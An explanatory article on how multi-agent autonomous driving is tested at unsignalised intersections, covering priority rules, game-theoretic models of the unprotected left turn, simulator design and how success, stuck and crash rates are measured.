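# Unsignalised intersections as a test of multi-agent autonomous driving: how success, stuck and crash outcomes are measured

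## The junction without traffic lights, and why researchers test on it

An unsignalised intersection is a junction without traffic lights. Drivers there work out the crossing order themselves from priority rules, any stop or yield signs, and what the other drivers seem to be doing. Researchers test one or more self-driving cars at these junctions, usually in a simulator, and record whether the cars get through, crash or get stuck.

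The simplest scene has two cars in it. At a small crossroads in a country that drives on the right, one car comes from the south and its driver wants to turn left, towards the west. Another comes from the north and its driver wants to go straight on. Their planned paths overlap on a patch of road near the middle, the conflict zone, which only one car can safely occupy at a time. Engineers call this an unprotected left turn, because no signal phase holds the oncoming traffic back. (A left turn on a plain green light, with the oncoming cars also on green, goes by the same name. Without lights, the turning driver may have to watch the cross street as well.)

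If a turn takes five seconds from a standing start, an oncoming car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 70 metres in that time. The turning driver can go if the car is 200 metres away but has to wait if it is 20 metres away. At 70 or 80 metres, her decision depends on whether the oncoming driver slows down, and that driver may be watching to see whether she goes.

### Who has priority

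Under section 21801 of the California Vehicle Code, a driver turning left must yield to oncoming vehicles "close enough to constitute a hazard", and must keep yielding until she can turn with reasonable safety. Once she has yielded and signalled, she may turn, and the oncoming drivers must then yield to her. The drivers have to judge for themselves when priority passes from one to the other. Arizona's left-turn statute, section 28-772, uses "immediate hazard" as its test. Neither statute specifies a distance or a number of seconds.

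Signs change who has to wait, but drivers must still exercise much of the same judgement. A driver at a stop sign on a side road must stop and yield to any traffic that is already close. She may then go, and section 21802 of the California code requires the others to yield to her. Section 21803 sets the same rule for yield signs, but without the compulsory stop. Section 21800 applies where there are no signs or where every approach has a stop sign. A driver yields to a car that has already entered from the other road, and if two cars enter at once from different roads, the driver on the left generally yields to the one on the right. If traffic lights have failed, the same section requires drivers to stop, then proceed when it is safe. It does not cover opposing cars when one of them is turning left, so the "hazard" test applies in that case.

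The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, teaches a ranked set of rules for all-way stops. The first car to stop goes first. If two cars arrive together, the one farthest to the right goes first, and if they face each other, the one going straight goes before the one turning left. A driver in doubt should let the other traffic go ahead, a rule NHTSA calls "When in Doubt, Bail Out" and places above the others. In Washington State, as a column in Kitsap Daily News points out, the statute only obliges drivers to yield to vehicles in the junction or dangerously close to it, and "first come, first served" is the official driver guide's interpretation of that statute.

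The rules differ in other countries. The Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* requires drivers to give way to vehicles from the right where traffic keeps right, and requires turning drivers to give way to traffic on the road they are leaving. In Britain, according to the motoring organisation RAC, nobody has priority at an unmarked crossroads.

These rules do not settle every case. If four cars reach an all-way stop together, each has another on its right, so under the right-hand rule all four must wait. Nobody moves either if every driver in doubt gives way. People resolve this with small signals. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) describes unsignalised junctions as "multi-agent negotiation zones", where drivers convey both right of way and timing implicitly, for instance by creeping forward or hesitating. A car that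 cannot read or send such signals may obey every rule and still get stuck. This happened to one of Google's test cars at a four-way stop in 2009, when it kept waiting for the human drivers to go while they kept inching forward, as Autoblog (2015) recounted from a New York Times report.

### What the test consists of

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a left-turn test simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. The method under test drives one car in their simulator, called the agent. The other 15 cars, called background vehicles, follow fixed formulas. Once a second, the agent observes the positions, speeds and headings of the cars within 60 metres and picks one of three actions: brake, hold its speed or accelerate. Its policy is the rule that turns these observations into its next action. An episode is one run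 of the scene, from when the cars are placed until a stopping condition is met, and here it covers 15 seconds.

A programmer can write a policy by hand, for example "go if the nearest car is more than four seconds away", or the computer can learn one by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards for good outcomes. In an early study, *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017), the learner gained 1 point for getting through, lost 10 for a collision and lost 0.01 for every time step. An episode had at most 100 steps of a fifth of a second, so a car that never moved lost one point in all. Even this small penalty encourages the car to go. If a crossing takes about five seconds, going scores better on average than sitting still for the whole episode as long as the chance of a crash is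 below roughly one in six (ignoring the discount on later rewards). A trained policy does much better than that because it can wait for a good gap. But the researchers chose how heavily to penalise a crash relative to lost time, and a different choice would have produced a more or less cautious car.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in a shared environment. This is harder than training a single car, because the behaviour of the traffic around each car keeps changing as the other cars learn. In self-play, the other cars are driven by copies of the policy being trained.

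Researchers use the label "multi-agent" for three different set-ups. In the simplest, used by Wang and colleagues, one agent drives among scripted cars. The scripted cars predict each other's positions three seconds ahead, and whichever has to yield brakes, but none of them learns. In the second set-up, the method under test drives several cars together. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (2025) covers runs with one, two and three controlled cars, using a bird's-eye view of the junction from a roadside unit. The third is mixed traffic, where several agents share the road with models of human drivers. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies the share of robot vehicles and the number of junctions without signals in a network of 14 junctions. Collision rates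 generally fell when the researchers turned the left-turning traffic into straight-through traffic.

A crash rate from one of these set-ups does not apply to another, because the other cars differ in how much they do to avoid a collision. Scripted cars that brake for the agent prevent some of its crashes. In one set of experiments, Isele and colleagues did not let the background cars slow down, so the agent was more likely to crash if it overlooked one. Cars trained together can learn habits that suit each other, but a model of a human driver may not share those habits.

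### Why one kind of failure is not enough

An episode is a success if all the vehicles being evaluated reach their destinations within the time limit without a crash. It is a crash if any of them collides with something. If none of them crashes but at least one fails to get through, the outcome is stuck, which studies detect in different ways. Researchers need to measure both kinds of failure because a car that never moves won't crash into anyone, so it would rank best on crash rate alone.

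Isele and colleagues compared their learned policies with a common hand-written rule, which estimates how many seconds the nearest car needs to arrive and goes only if that figure exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold for each scene at the lowest value that gave no collisions, then ran 10,000 trials per scene. In the hardest scene, a straight crossing of six busy lanes, the rule had no collisions but got through only 39.2% of the time and timed out in the other 60.8% of trials. A policy that acted at random got through 29.9% of the time. The best learned policy got through in 98.46% of trials and crashed in 0.84%. Which of the two drives better depends on how heavily crashes are weighted against time-outs, but the rule wins if only collisions are counted.

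Current work reports the same two measures. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), the planner was tested on an unprotected left turn in 20 runs, with no collisions and one run counted as deadlock (5%). One of the planners it was compared with got stuck because it could not determine whether the oncoming car would yield, and another waited unnecessarily for that car to pass.

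On a real road, a stuck car can hold up other traffic. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis treated them as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 on the Saturday, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But some cars first requested a confirmation check, and a backlog of requests caused delays that added to the congestion. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Excess caution may also cause crashes. *SMARTS* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2020) reports that 57% of self-driving car crashes in California in 2018 were rear-end collisions and 29% were sideswipes, in all of which the other car hit the self-driving car, and attributes them to the self-driving cars' conservative style. That explanation is plausible, but the percentages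 alone do not establish it.

### How the left turn became a standard task

In 2007, driverless cars had to share junctions in the Urban Challenge, a public race held by the US military research agency DARPA. One qualifying course was a series of four-way stops, where the cars had to recognise other vehicles, work out the order of precedence and cross when their turn came. Eleven teams reached the final, and two of the driverless cars collided during the event. Isele and colleagues cite "failure to anticipate vehicle intent" as one of the reasons. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) considered future junctions where every car drives itself and no central manager assigns the turns.

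The studies that set the pattern for the left-turn test controlled only one car. In *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*, Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer (2017) had a stationary car at a T-junction turn left or right into simulated traffic. They counted a success when it crossed without a crash or a timeout. Their planner, which kept a running estimate of what each other driver was doing, succeeded in every right turn over a thousand simulations. On the left turn it succeeded in 99.0% and collided in 0.2%. The simple threshold rule scored 100% on both turns. A month later, Isele and colleagues reported 99.7% for the same rule on their basic left turn, with a car every five seconds on average. The turn was therefore close to solved from the beginning in light traffic. It becomes difficult when traffic is denser and other drivers respond to what the car does.

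Zhou and colleagues addressed that second difficulty in 2020 with SMARTS, a simulator for training many agents together. They argued that driving among other road users is fundamentally a multi-agent problem. They complained that most research still relied on hand-written rules or, at best, a single learning car, and that papers used small one-off simulations that nobody maintained. In their view, a simulator should use its computing power to model sophisticated traffic at places such as unprotected left turns, while simpler models could handle a quiet stretch of highway.

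The task is now standard in single-car tests as well. The CARLA Leaderboard is a public benchmark that tests one self-driving car at a time. Its *Traffic Scenarios* include the unprotected left turn as scenario 2 and negotiation at an unsignalised junction as scenario 4, which assumes that the first car to enter has priority. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a four-way left turn without signals as its first test. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the unprotected left turn as its main test because it is widely regarded as one of the hardest manoeuvres in urban driving.

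"Unprotected lefts are one of the trickiest things you can do in driving," Nathaniel Fairfield, an engineer at Waymo, told Popular Science. He said the car has to predict what people will do, and sometimes has to try to get them to yield without committing to the turn. Engineers can rehearse this without risk in a simulator, where they can change the lanes, the number of cars and how accommodating the other drivers are. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a classification of 21 driving behaviours, ranks the unprotected left turn highest for safety demands. Some of those demands come from pedestrians on the crosswalks, who are missing from the two-car scene.

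## Why the left turn is a coordination problem

The two drivers at the crossroads have nearly the same interests. Each wants to cross soon but would far rather wait than crash. They disagree only over who goes first, and neither loses much by going second. Coordination is difficult because each must decide without knowing what the other will do. Game theorists model this as a game of Chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

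### One choice, made once

Suppose the two drivers each choose once, at the same moment, whether to go or yield. A driver who crosses first gets no penalty, and one who crosses second gets a penalty of 1 for the delay. If both yield, each gets a penalty of 2, because they have lost time and still have to settle the order. If both go, they crash and each gets a penalty of 100. Each cell lists the turning driver's penalty first.

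| | Oncoming driver goes | Oncoming driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Turning driver goes | 100, 100 | 0, 1 |
| Turning driver yields | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two of the four outcomes are good, and both are stable. If the oncoming driver goes, the turning driver loses 1 by yielding and 100 by going, so she yields. If she yields, he loses nothing by going and 2 by yielding, so he goes. The same reasoning works with the roles swapped. Each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither driver can do better by changing only their own choice. But neither equilibrium is better overall, since the drivers' combined loss is 1 in both. Better brakes and sensors would not determine which driver should go either.

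If nothing tells the two drivers apart, they may well behave alike. In the only equilibrium where they do, each chooses at random whether to go or yield. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a crash, 2 for a standstill, 1 for going second and 0 for going first. If the other driver goes with probability q, the average penalty is 100q for going and q + 2(1 − q), or 2 − q, for yielding. A driver has reason to randomise only if these are equal, so 101q = 2 and q = 2/101, just under 2%. Both drivers then wait about 96% of the time, (99/101)², and crash about 0.04% of the time, (2/101)². One car crosses cleanly ahead of the other in the remaining 3.9%. Each driver's average penalty is 1.98, almost as high as in a certain standstill and about twice the penalty for always going second.

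The same figure works as a threshold. A driver should go only if she is more than 98% sure that the other will yield.

Raising the penalty for a crash reduces crashes almost entirely by making the drivers wait more often, and it doesn't help them agree on who goes first. With a penalty of C in place of 100, each driver goes with probability 2/(C + 1). At C = 10, they crash in 3.3% of encounters and both wait in 67%. At C = 1,000, they crash in 0.0004% and both wait in 99.6%.

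University courses teach close variants of this game. In Roth's *Correlated Equilibria* (2017), a driver gets 1 point for going while the other stops, nothing for stopping and −100 for a crash. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/101, and both stop about 98% of the time. In Kesselheim's lecture notes (2020), also called *Correlated Equilibria*, a driver loses 1 point for stopping, whatever the other driver does. In both versions, a driver does no worse when both stop than when giving way to the other, so drivers go even less often than in the table above.

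Roth's remedy is a traffic light that shows green to one driver and red to the other, with each driver getting green half the time. Both have a selfish reason to obey. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green, so stopping is her best reply. With the costs in the table, the light would cut each driver's average cost from 1.98 to 0.5. Priority rules can also coordinate drivers at an unsignalised intersection if both apply them in the same way, but two drivers may apply California's "hazard" test for left turns differently.

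Training rewards imply a similar threshold. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) describes cars that earn 50 points for crossing, lose 300 for a crash and lose 5 for each time step that ends in neither, with one decision a second. If such a car could cross safely after waiting one more second, waiting would earn it 45 points. Going at once would earn an expected 50 − 350c points, where c is the chance of a crash, so going at once is better only if c is below about 1.4%. The rewards determine how much risk is worth taking to save a second, but not how likely the other driver is to yield.

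### The same choice, repeated

Drivers who have both waited can choose again. Let each car go with a fixed probability p in every round, independently of the other, until at least one of them goes or T rounds have passed. If exactly one goes, assume that the other follows safely. Both wait in a given round with probability (1 − p)², so the chance that they are still standing there at the end is

stuck = (1 − p)^(2T).

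A round that ends the wait is either a clean crossing, with probability 2p(1 − p), or a crash, with probability p². Crashes therefore make up p²/[p² + 2p(1 − p)] of these rounds, which simplifies to p/(2 − p). Multiplying by the chance that the wait ends at all gives

crash = [p/(2 − p)] × [1 − (1 − p)^(2T)].

The rest is success.

| Chance of going in each round (p) | Rounds (T) | Success | Stuck | Crash |
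|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/101 | 10 | 32.6% | 67.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 83.2% | 12.2% | 4.6% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 93.3% | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 66.7% | about 0% | 33.3% |

The first row uses the probability from the single game for comparison, although drivers who knew they would get more rounds would choose differently. At that probability, only one in a hundred settled encounters is a crash, but just a third of encounters are settled after ten rounds, and it takes 75 rounds to bring the stuck rate below 5%. Drivers who toss a coin almost never get stuck, but they crash a third of the time.

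The two middle rows describe the same drivers under different time limits. Doubling the limit resolves most of the standstills. The success rate rises by about 10 percentage points, but the crash rate also rises by 0.6 points, because each extra round is another chance for both cars to go at once. A longer time limit can therefore raise the measured crash rate without any change in how the cars drive.

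If both drivers go with the same fixed probability p in each round, no value of p prevents both crashes and stuck encounters. With ten rounds, the success rate is highest when p is about one in six, which gives 88.5% success, 8.7% crashes and 2.7% stuck. If one driver always went and the other always yielded, every encounter would succeed.

The model leaves out most of what real drivers use to arrive at such a division of roles. It has no priority rules, and its drivers do not react to each other, so the chance of going is the same in round ten as in round one, whatever the other car has just done. It also ignores speed and position, which limit what a driver can choose. A car doing 50 kilometres an hour needs about 24 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. Once it is closer than that to the conflict zone, its driver can no longer yield, and if the turning driver can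 see this, she knows she has to wait.

### Drivers who are closing in on each other

In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) added position to the game. Their model applies to two vehicles at an unsignalised intersection, or equally to a vehicle and a pedestrian. They found that if position is the only signal of intent, the best behaviour for both sides must include some chance of letting a collision happen, because a driver who knows the other car will always stop in time never has to yield.

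The Sequential Chicken model divides each path into squares. On every turn, each player advances one square (slow) or two (fast). The model measures the penalties for lost time and for a crash in seconds. The solver works backwards from the meeting point, treating each pair of positions as a small go-or-yield game whose payoffs are the values of the next positions. In the solution, the chance of yielding on a given turn rises towards one half as the players approach. Once one slows and the other doesn't, the faster one passes first. The players can't stop completely, which keeps the game finite but also means the model can't represent the standstill that the repeated game easily produces.

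Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried this with a real vehicle and 27 pedestrians, each of whom crossed its path 20 times. They were concerned with the "freezing robot problem", in which pedestrians learn to step in front of a vehicle that yields to everyone, so it may make no progress. As the model predicts, hardly anyone had yielded four metres from the meeting point, but nearly everyone had by the end if the vehicle had not. However, the best fit treated a crash as no worse than a three-second delay, and nobody would judge a real collision that way. The vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres a second with a person on board who could cut the power, and Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding an uncomfortably close pass as well as contact. The experiment supports the shape of the yielding curve at very low speed, but it doesn't show how drivers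 weigh a crash at 50 kilometres an hour.

### What each driver expects of the other

Unlike equilibrium models, level-k theory allows drivers' expectations of each other to be wrong. A level-0 driver decides without considering what others will do. A driver at any higher level assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below her and picks the best reply to what they would do.

In *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) tested self-driving software in simulated traffic made up of drivers who reason to different depths about one another. A level-0 driver treats all other vehicles as stationary obstacles, so it drives as if everyone will give way. A level-1 driver expects others to drive like this, so it is cautious. A level-2 driver expects others to be cautious, so it pushes ahead. The researchers filled their traffic with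 levels 1 and 2 because experiments suggest that most people reason to one of those depths. Every quarter of a second, each simulated driver compares sequences of four actions, such as braking or accelerating, that cover the next second, and carries out the first action of the best sequence.

Tian and colleagues put three of these vehicles into a junction. When level-1 and level-2 drivers met, the cautious level-1 drivers generally let the level-2 drivers through. Three level-1 drivers deadlocked at a T-junction because each yielded to the others. Three level-2 drivers collided at the crossroads, at the T-junction and at a roundabout because each expected the others to yield. Deadlock and collision are the bad outcomes in the go-or-yield table, and these drivers reached them by reasoning sensibly from false beliefs. A level-2 driver would be right to go if the other driver were level-1.

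The researchers chose those starting positions to show the failures, and they note that drivers of the same level do not always fail. They then randomised the starts and measured how often a single observed car succeeded over 2,000 episodes. The success rate fell as the number of vehicles rose, in every combination of levels and at all three junction types. It was lowest for a level-2 car among other level-2 cars. Roundabouts had the highest success rates.

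One way out is to estimate what kind of driver is coming. Tian and colleagues programmed a car to compare each driver's last action with what a level-1 and a level-2 driver would have done, and to shift its estimate towards the closer match. It got through three-car scenes in which cars with a fixed level had failed. On a larger road network with four junctions, though, it still crashed and got stuck more often as traffic grew denser. In one case it and a level-1 car each yielded to the other at the entrance to a roundabout. It did eventually go, but so late that the episode counted as a deadlock. (How to tell such a car from one that is rightly waiting is a separate problem.)

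The researchers also tested a simple rule, under which the car yields to any vehicle within 14 metres whose path conflicts with its own. As traffic became denser, this car's stuck rate kept climbing, while its collision rate first rose and then fell because the car was constantly yielding.

Varying the 14-metre distance showed that more caution did not always help. Between 6 and 7.5 metres, the car did well among level-1 drivers, who gave way to it, but badly among level-2 drivers. Between 7.5 and 11 metres, it did worst in every kind of traffic, apparently because it was neither bold nor cautious enough for other drivers to adapt to. A distance of 11.5 to 13 metres worked in all traffic, but beyond that the car often failed to enter the junction. In one crash under the 14-metre rule, the car stopped inside a roundabout for a vehicle that was still some way off, and another driver who had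 expected it to keep going ran into it.

It is less certain how closely this resembles real traffic. Tian and colleagues reproduced two recorded scenes from a T-junction and compared average speeds with 56 recorded cases. Their simulated cars were slower than the real ones, partly because the model caps speed at 18 kilometres an hour. These are reasonable checks on how the cars move, but they provide little evidence of what share of drivers reason at each level. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) proposes estimating those shares from recordings of ordinary driving.

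Both failures also occur in policies that nobody programmed to be timid or bold. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained such policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The collision penalty varied at random from car to car, so some drivers avoided crashes above all else and others largely ignored them. For testing, the researchers set the penalty to its maximum and put the policy among cars driven by other software. It sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming the other way. Both cars braked in time, but then neither acted to resolve the standoff. This happened on an open stretch of road, but it is the same coordination problem as the left turn. One of their models had 15 collisions with other vehicles, two of which came from not yielding at a four-way stop.

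Sisask and colleagues gave no reward for stopping at stop signs, and the policy learned by trial and error to stop mainly when another vehicle was approaching. Of 117 recorded stop-sign violations, 62% involved no vehicle that the policy needed to respond to. In another 24%, it yielded, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation, so its yielding was not reliable enough.

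### More than two cars

If n cars all have paths that conflict with one another, they can cross in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is 2 for two cars, 6 for three, 24 for four and 40,320 for eight. At a real junction some paths don't conflict, such as those of two cars going straight in opposite directions, so fewer of the orders differ in practice.

Deciding who goes first in each pair of cars doesn't guarantee an order for the whole group. Three cars form three pairs, each with two possible answers to who goes first, which makes eight combinations. Six of them give an order. In the other two, the cars wait for each other in a circle (A for B, B for C and C for A, or the reverse), and nobody moves. With four cars there are 64 combinations, and 40 of them contain a circle of this kind. The four-car standoff under the right-hand rule is an example.

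A car can affect a driver's decision even if their paths never cross. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) simulated three vehicles, with the third in conflict with the second but not with the first. In one run, the third car yielded to the second, and the first, which had arrived later than the second, yielded too. If the third car had held up the second, the first might have had time to cross. According to the study, a car that takes such neighbours into account should do less unnecessary waiting.

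The number of possible crossing orders is a problem even for a computer with full information about every car. *Cooperative Driving at Unsignalized Intersections Using Tree Search* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) assumed that every car instantly shares its position, speed and intentions by radio. Cars in one lane can't overtake each other, which rules out most of the 20! possible orders for 20 cars on single-lane approaches, but nearly 10 billion remain. First come, first served ranked about 4.6 billionth by total delay, close to the middle. A search that examined only promising orders found the 648th best in a fraction of a second.

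The gap was large in heavy traffic. At a bigger junction with 450 cars per lane per hour, the average delay was 41.7 seconds under first come, first served and 4.9 seconds with the search. At 150 cars per lane per hour, the delays were 1.3 and 0.4 seconds, so first come, first served adds little delay on a quiet road. Drivers can also follow it without exchanging messages, as long as they agree on who arrived first.

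### Movement as a signal

Without messages, a driver may not know which cars she is in conflict with, because she doesn't know where they are going. If three other cars might each turn left, turn right or go straight, there are 27 combinations of routes. Turn signals help when people use them. Otherwise she has to infer the other drivers' intentions from how their cars move, while they infer hers the same way.

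Mavrogiannis, DeCastro and Srinivasa (2020), in *Implicit Multiagent Coordination at Unsignalized Intersections via Multimodal Inference*, built a planner around this two-way inference. They start from the fact that the roads allow only a limited number of sensible outcomes. In the left-turn scene, the turning car passes either before or after the oncoming one, and thousands of slightly different trajectories produce the same outcome. To track outcomes for several cars, they use topological braids from mathematics. Each car's position plotted against time forms a strand, and the strands cross over and under one another according to which car passes in front of which. A short string of symbols records the crossings. They estimate that four cars over ten time steps have about 10^41 possible joint trajectories but at most 7,777 braids of the length that came up most often.

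Each car runs the planner separately. The planner simulates possible futures, sorts them by braid, discounts those that look like collisions and assigns each outcome a probability. It then picks the speed that leaves the least uncertainty about which outcome will happen, measured as entropy, −Σ P log₂ P. If "I pass first" and "you pass first" are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, and at 90% against 10% it is 0.47 bits. Slowing down early can reduce the entropy even when there is still plenty of room, because it shows the other cars which order is emerging. Human drivers do roughly the same when they brake a little sooner than they have to.

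Mavrogiannis and colleagues use the left turn only as an illustration. In their tests, every car went straight across and chose between a low and a high speed. They ran 144 tests with two cars, 125 with three and 81 with four, comparing the full planner with a version that reasoned about individual trajectories instead of braids. The full planner had 95% fewer collisions with two cars, 65% fewer with three and 66% fewer with four, but the cars took somewhat longer to cross. When one car ignored all the others, the braid planners still had less than half as many collisions as the trajectory planners with three and four cars.

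These reductions are large, but they are measured against a simplified version of the same planner, and every car could see all the others perfectly. Except in the runs with an inattentive car, all the cars also used the same method, so each one was signalling to cars designed to respond to its signals. A human driver might interpret the same early braking as hesitation.

### Taking the left turn away

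If conflicting paths cause the problem, removing left turns should reduce collisions. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from December 2025, tested this on its 14-junction network, with about 7,900 vehicles passing through in each simulated run, as before. It compared collision rates before and after removing left turns for each combination of five mixes of junctions with and without signals and four shares of robot vehicles, 20 comparisons in all. The collision rate is the proportion of vehicles involved in at least one collision.

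The collision rate fell in 14 of the 20 combinations. With four unsignalised junctions, ten signalised ones and 60% robot vehicles, it dropped from 2.48% to 0.93%. In the network with ten unsignalised junctions and four signalised ones, it rose at every share of robot vehicles, and at 80% it more than doubled, from 0.59% to 1.33%. The rate also rose in two other combinations, but one of those increases, from 0.63% to 0.66%, was so small that it may be due to chance.

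The study suggests that removing the left turns increased conflicts elsewhere in that layout, but it did not test this explanation. The explanation is plausible because a vehicle that goes straight instead of turning reaches a different junction next, where traffic may be heavier. The turns were also removed at junctions with signals, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unprotected left turns from the effect of rerouting traffic across the whole network.

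## How the test scene is built

The designer of a test junction chooses its roads, its traffic and its rules for ending a run, and each choice makes some outcomes more likely than others. These choices are easiest to see in highway-env, a small open-source simulator, because its junction code is short enough to read in full.

### Roads, starting positions and traffic

The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env* defines a crossing of two roads with one lane in each direction, where the horizontal road has priority. Each movement has a rank, from 3 for going straight or turning right from the horizontal road down to 0 for turning left from the vertical road. By default, the agent comes from the south and turns left towards the west, so it has the lowest rank. It therefore has to wait more often than a car going straight along the horizontal road, which raises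 the stuck rate of cautious policies and the crash rate of aggressive ones.

The agent starts about 35 metres before the junction, at 10 metres a second. The program places a "challenger" on a randomly chosen approach, a car at roughly the same distance that will go straight on at about 8 metres a second. Without the challenger, the agent would often cross an empty junction, and almost any policy would do well. The program also removes cars within 20 metres of the agent, because they might collide with it before it makes its first decision.

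An episode lasts 13 seconds. The agent must cover about 80 metres to count as arrived, which takes about nine seconds at its top speed of 9 metres a second. That leaves only about four seconds for slowing down or waiting, so one long wait is enough to cause a timeout.

*ULTRA* (Elsayed, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2020) presents a left-turn benchmark with far more varied scenes. One agent has two minutes to get through a T-junction or a crossroads with two to six lanes, and the speed limit on the main road is 50, 70 or 100 kilometres an hour. Extra lanes make the crossing longer and bring more traffic, because the program adds vehicles to each lane separately. Every tenth of a second, a new vehicle enters each lane with a probability of 2% in low traffic, 4% in medium and 6% in high, which averages one vehicle per lane every 5, 2.5 or 1.7 seconds.

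Elsayed and colleagues first let SUMO, a program that simulates ordinary traffic, drive all the vehicles for a while. The agent then takes over one of the cars that are going to turn left. They do this because an agent that started in an empty scene could leave before the other cars arrived.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, measured how much density matters. They trained an agent at seven unsignalised intersections in CARLA, a simulator with cameras and detailed physics, and tested it at three others. They defined density as the number of cars and obstacles in the scene, as a share of the maximum it allows. Their full method had these results:

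| Density | Success | Crash | Off the road | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% | 0.0% |

The policy was the same in all three rows, but as traffic became denser, crashes nearly doubled and success fell by a third. Denser traffic did not make this agent time out. In Tian and colleagues' study, however, the car that yielded to everything within 14 metres got stuck more and more often. Density makes the task harder, but the policy determines whether crashes or timeouts become more common.

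Density figures from different simulators are not comparable. In MetaDrive, another open-source simulator, the density setting has no obvious relationship to the number of vehicles, according to its guide, *Environments*. On ten sample maps in the guide, a density of 0.1 produced 8 vehicles on average and a density of 0.5 produced 43.

### What the agents see and control

The simulators differ most in how much of the work of driving they leave to the agent.

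| Simulator | What the agent receives | What the agent controls |
|---|---|---|
| highway-env | Exact positions, speeds and headings of up to 15 vehicles | A target speed of 0, 4.5 or 9 metres a second |
| SMARTS, as used in 2020 | Exact data on up to 8 neighbours, and a picture from above | Keep lane, slow down, turn left, turn right |
| MetaDrive | Simulated laser scans or camera images | Steering and acceleration |
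| CARLA, as used by Abouelazm and colleagues | A camera image and laser scans | A target speed and a position in the lane |

In highway-env, the agent doesn't have to interpret camera images, and in the standard scene the simulator steers for it. Nearly all its failures therefore come from going at the wrong moment or not going at all. In CARLA, an agent may also overlook a car or run off the road. Those errors matter for a complete self-driving system, but they lower the success rate for reasons other than poor coordination. The same policy for choosing gaps in traffic could therefore score well in highway-env and badly in CARLA.

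CARLA's realism also takes computing time. Elsayed and colleagues considered its graphics computationally demanding and built ULTRA on SMARTS, which focuses on how other road users behave. MetaDrive also simulates sensors and physics, and can run at up to 1,500 frames a second on an ordinary PC. The left-turn scenario on the CARLA Leaderboard occurs at junctions both with and without traffic lights, so it doesn't test only unsignalised intersections.

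An agent cannot tell what other drivers will do from their exact positions alone. The highway-env scene can also show the agent where the other cars are heading, but this option is off by default. In ULTRA, the agent can see whether a vehicle is a car or a bus, but not whether its driver is aggressive. *Nocturne*, a simulator for studying coordination, hides from the agent whatever a human driver could not see. An agent with a blocked view must either wait longer or accept more risk, so either the stuck rate or the crash rate is likely to rise.

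An agent that makes decisions less often has to leave larger gaps or it will crash more. In the default highway-env scene, an agent makes one decision a second, so a car moving at 10 metres a second covers 10 metres between decisions. In MetaDrive, which allows ten decisions a second, the same car covers one metre.

### Who drives the other cars

In ULTRA, 85% of the background drivers are normal, and the rest are divided equally into aggressive drivers, cautious drivers and "blockers", who accelerate very slowly. The aggressive ones can accelerate at 15 metres per second squared, which takes them from standstill to 100 kilometres an hour in under two seconds. They keep a minimum gap of one centimetre. They make the test harder, though hardly any real car could drive like this. (How realistic simulated drivers need to be is a question for later.)

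Every vehicle at MetaDrive's multi-agent junction is an agent. The junction is four-way and allows U-turns. It starts with 30 vehicles, and new ones replace those that finish or crash, so it stays busy and a jam has little chance to clear by itself. The SMARTS turning tasks from 2023 also allow several agents. The simulator copies a single policy into every agent, and each copy acts separately. If the policy is cautious, all the agents are cautious, which is how Tian and colleagues' three cars deadlocked.

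### Rewards and stopping conditions

If crossing earns R points, a crash loses C and standing still earns nothing, going scores better on average than never going when the chance of a crash is below R/(R + C). ULTRA gives 100 points for reaching the goal and takes away 10 for a crash, so the threshold is 91% if the smaller rewards are ignored. In Isele and colleagues' study, the threshold was about one in six. An agent in ULTRA still does better by waiting for a safe gap, but the penalty for misjudging one is much smaller relative to the reward for crossing.

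highway-env also rewards speed. At one decision a second, the agent earns up to 1 point a second for driving at 9 metres a second, plus 1 for arriving, and loses 5 for a crash. A car that drove flat out and crashed after five seconds would collect four or five points for speed and then lose five. It would finish roughly level with a car that never moved.

Abouelazm and colleagues describe an agent blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait, but the agent may drive into the obstacle because the penalties for waiting eventually exceed the penalty for a crash. If the penalty is 0.1 points for each step and 10 points for a crash, this happens after 100 steps.

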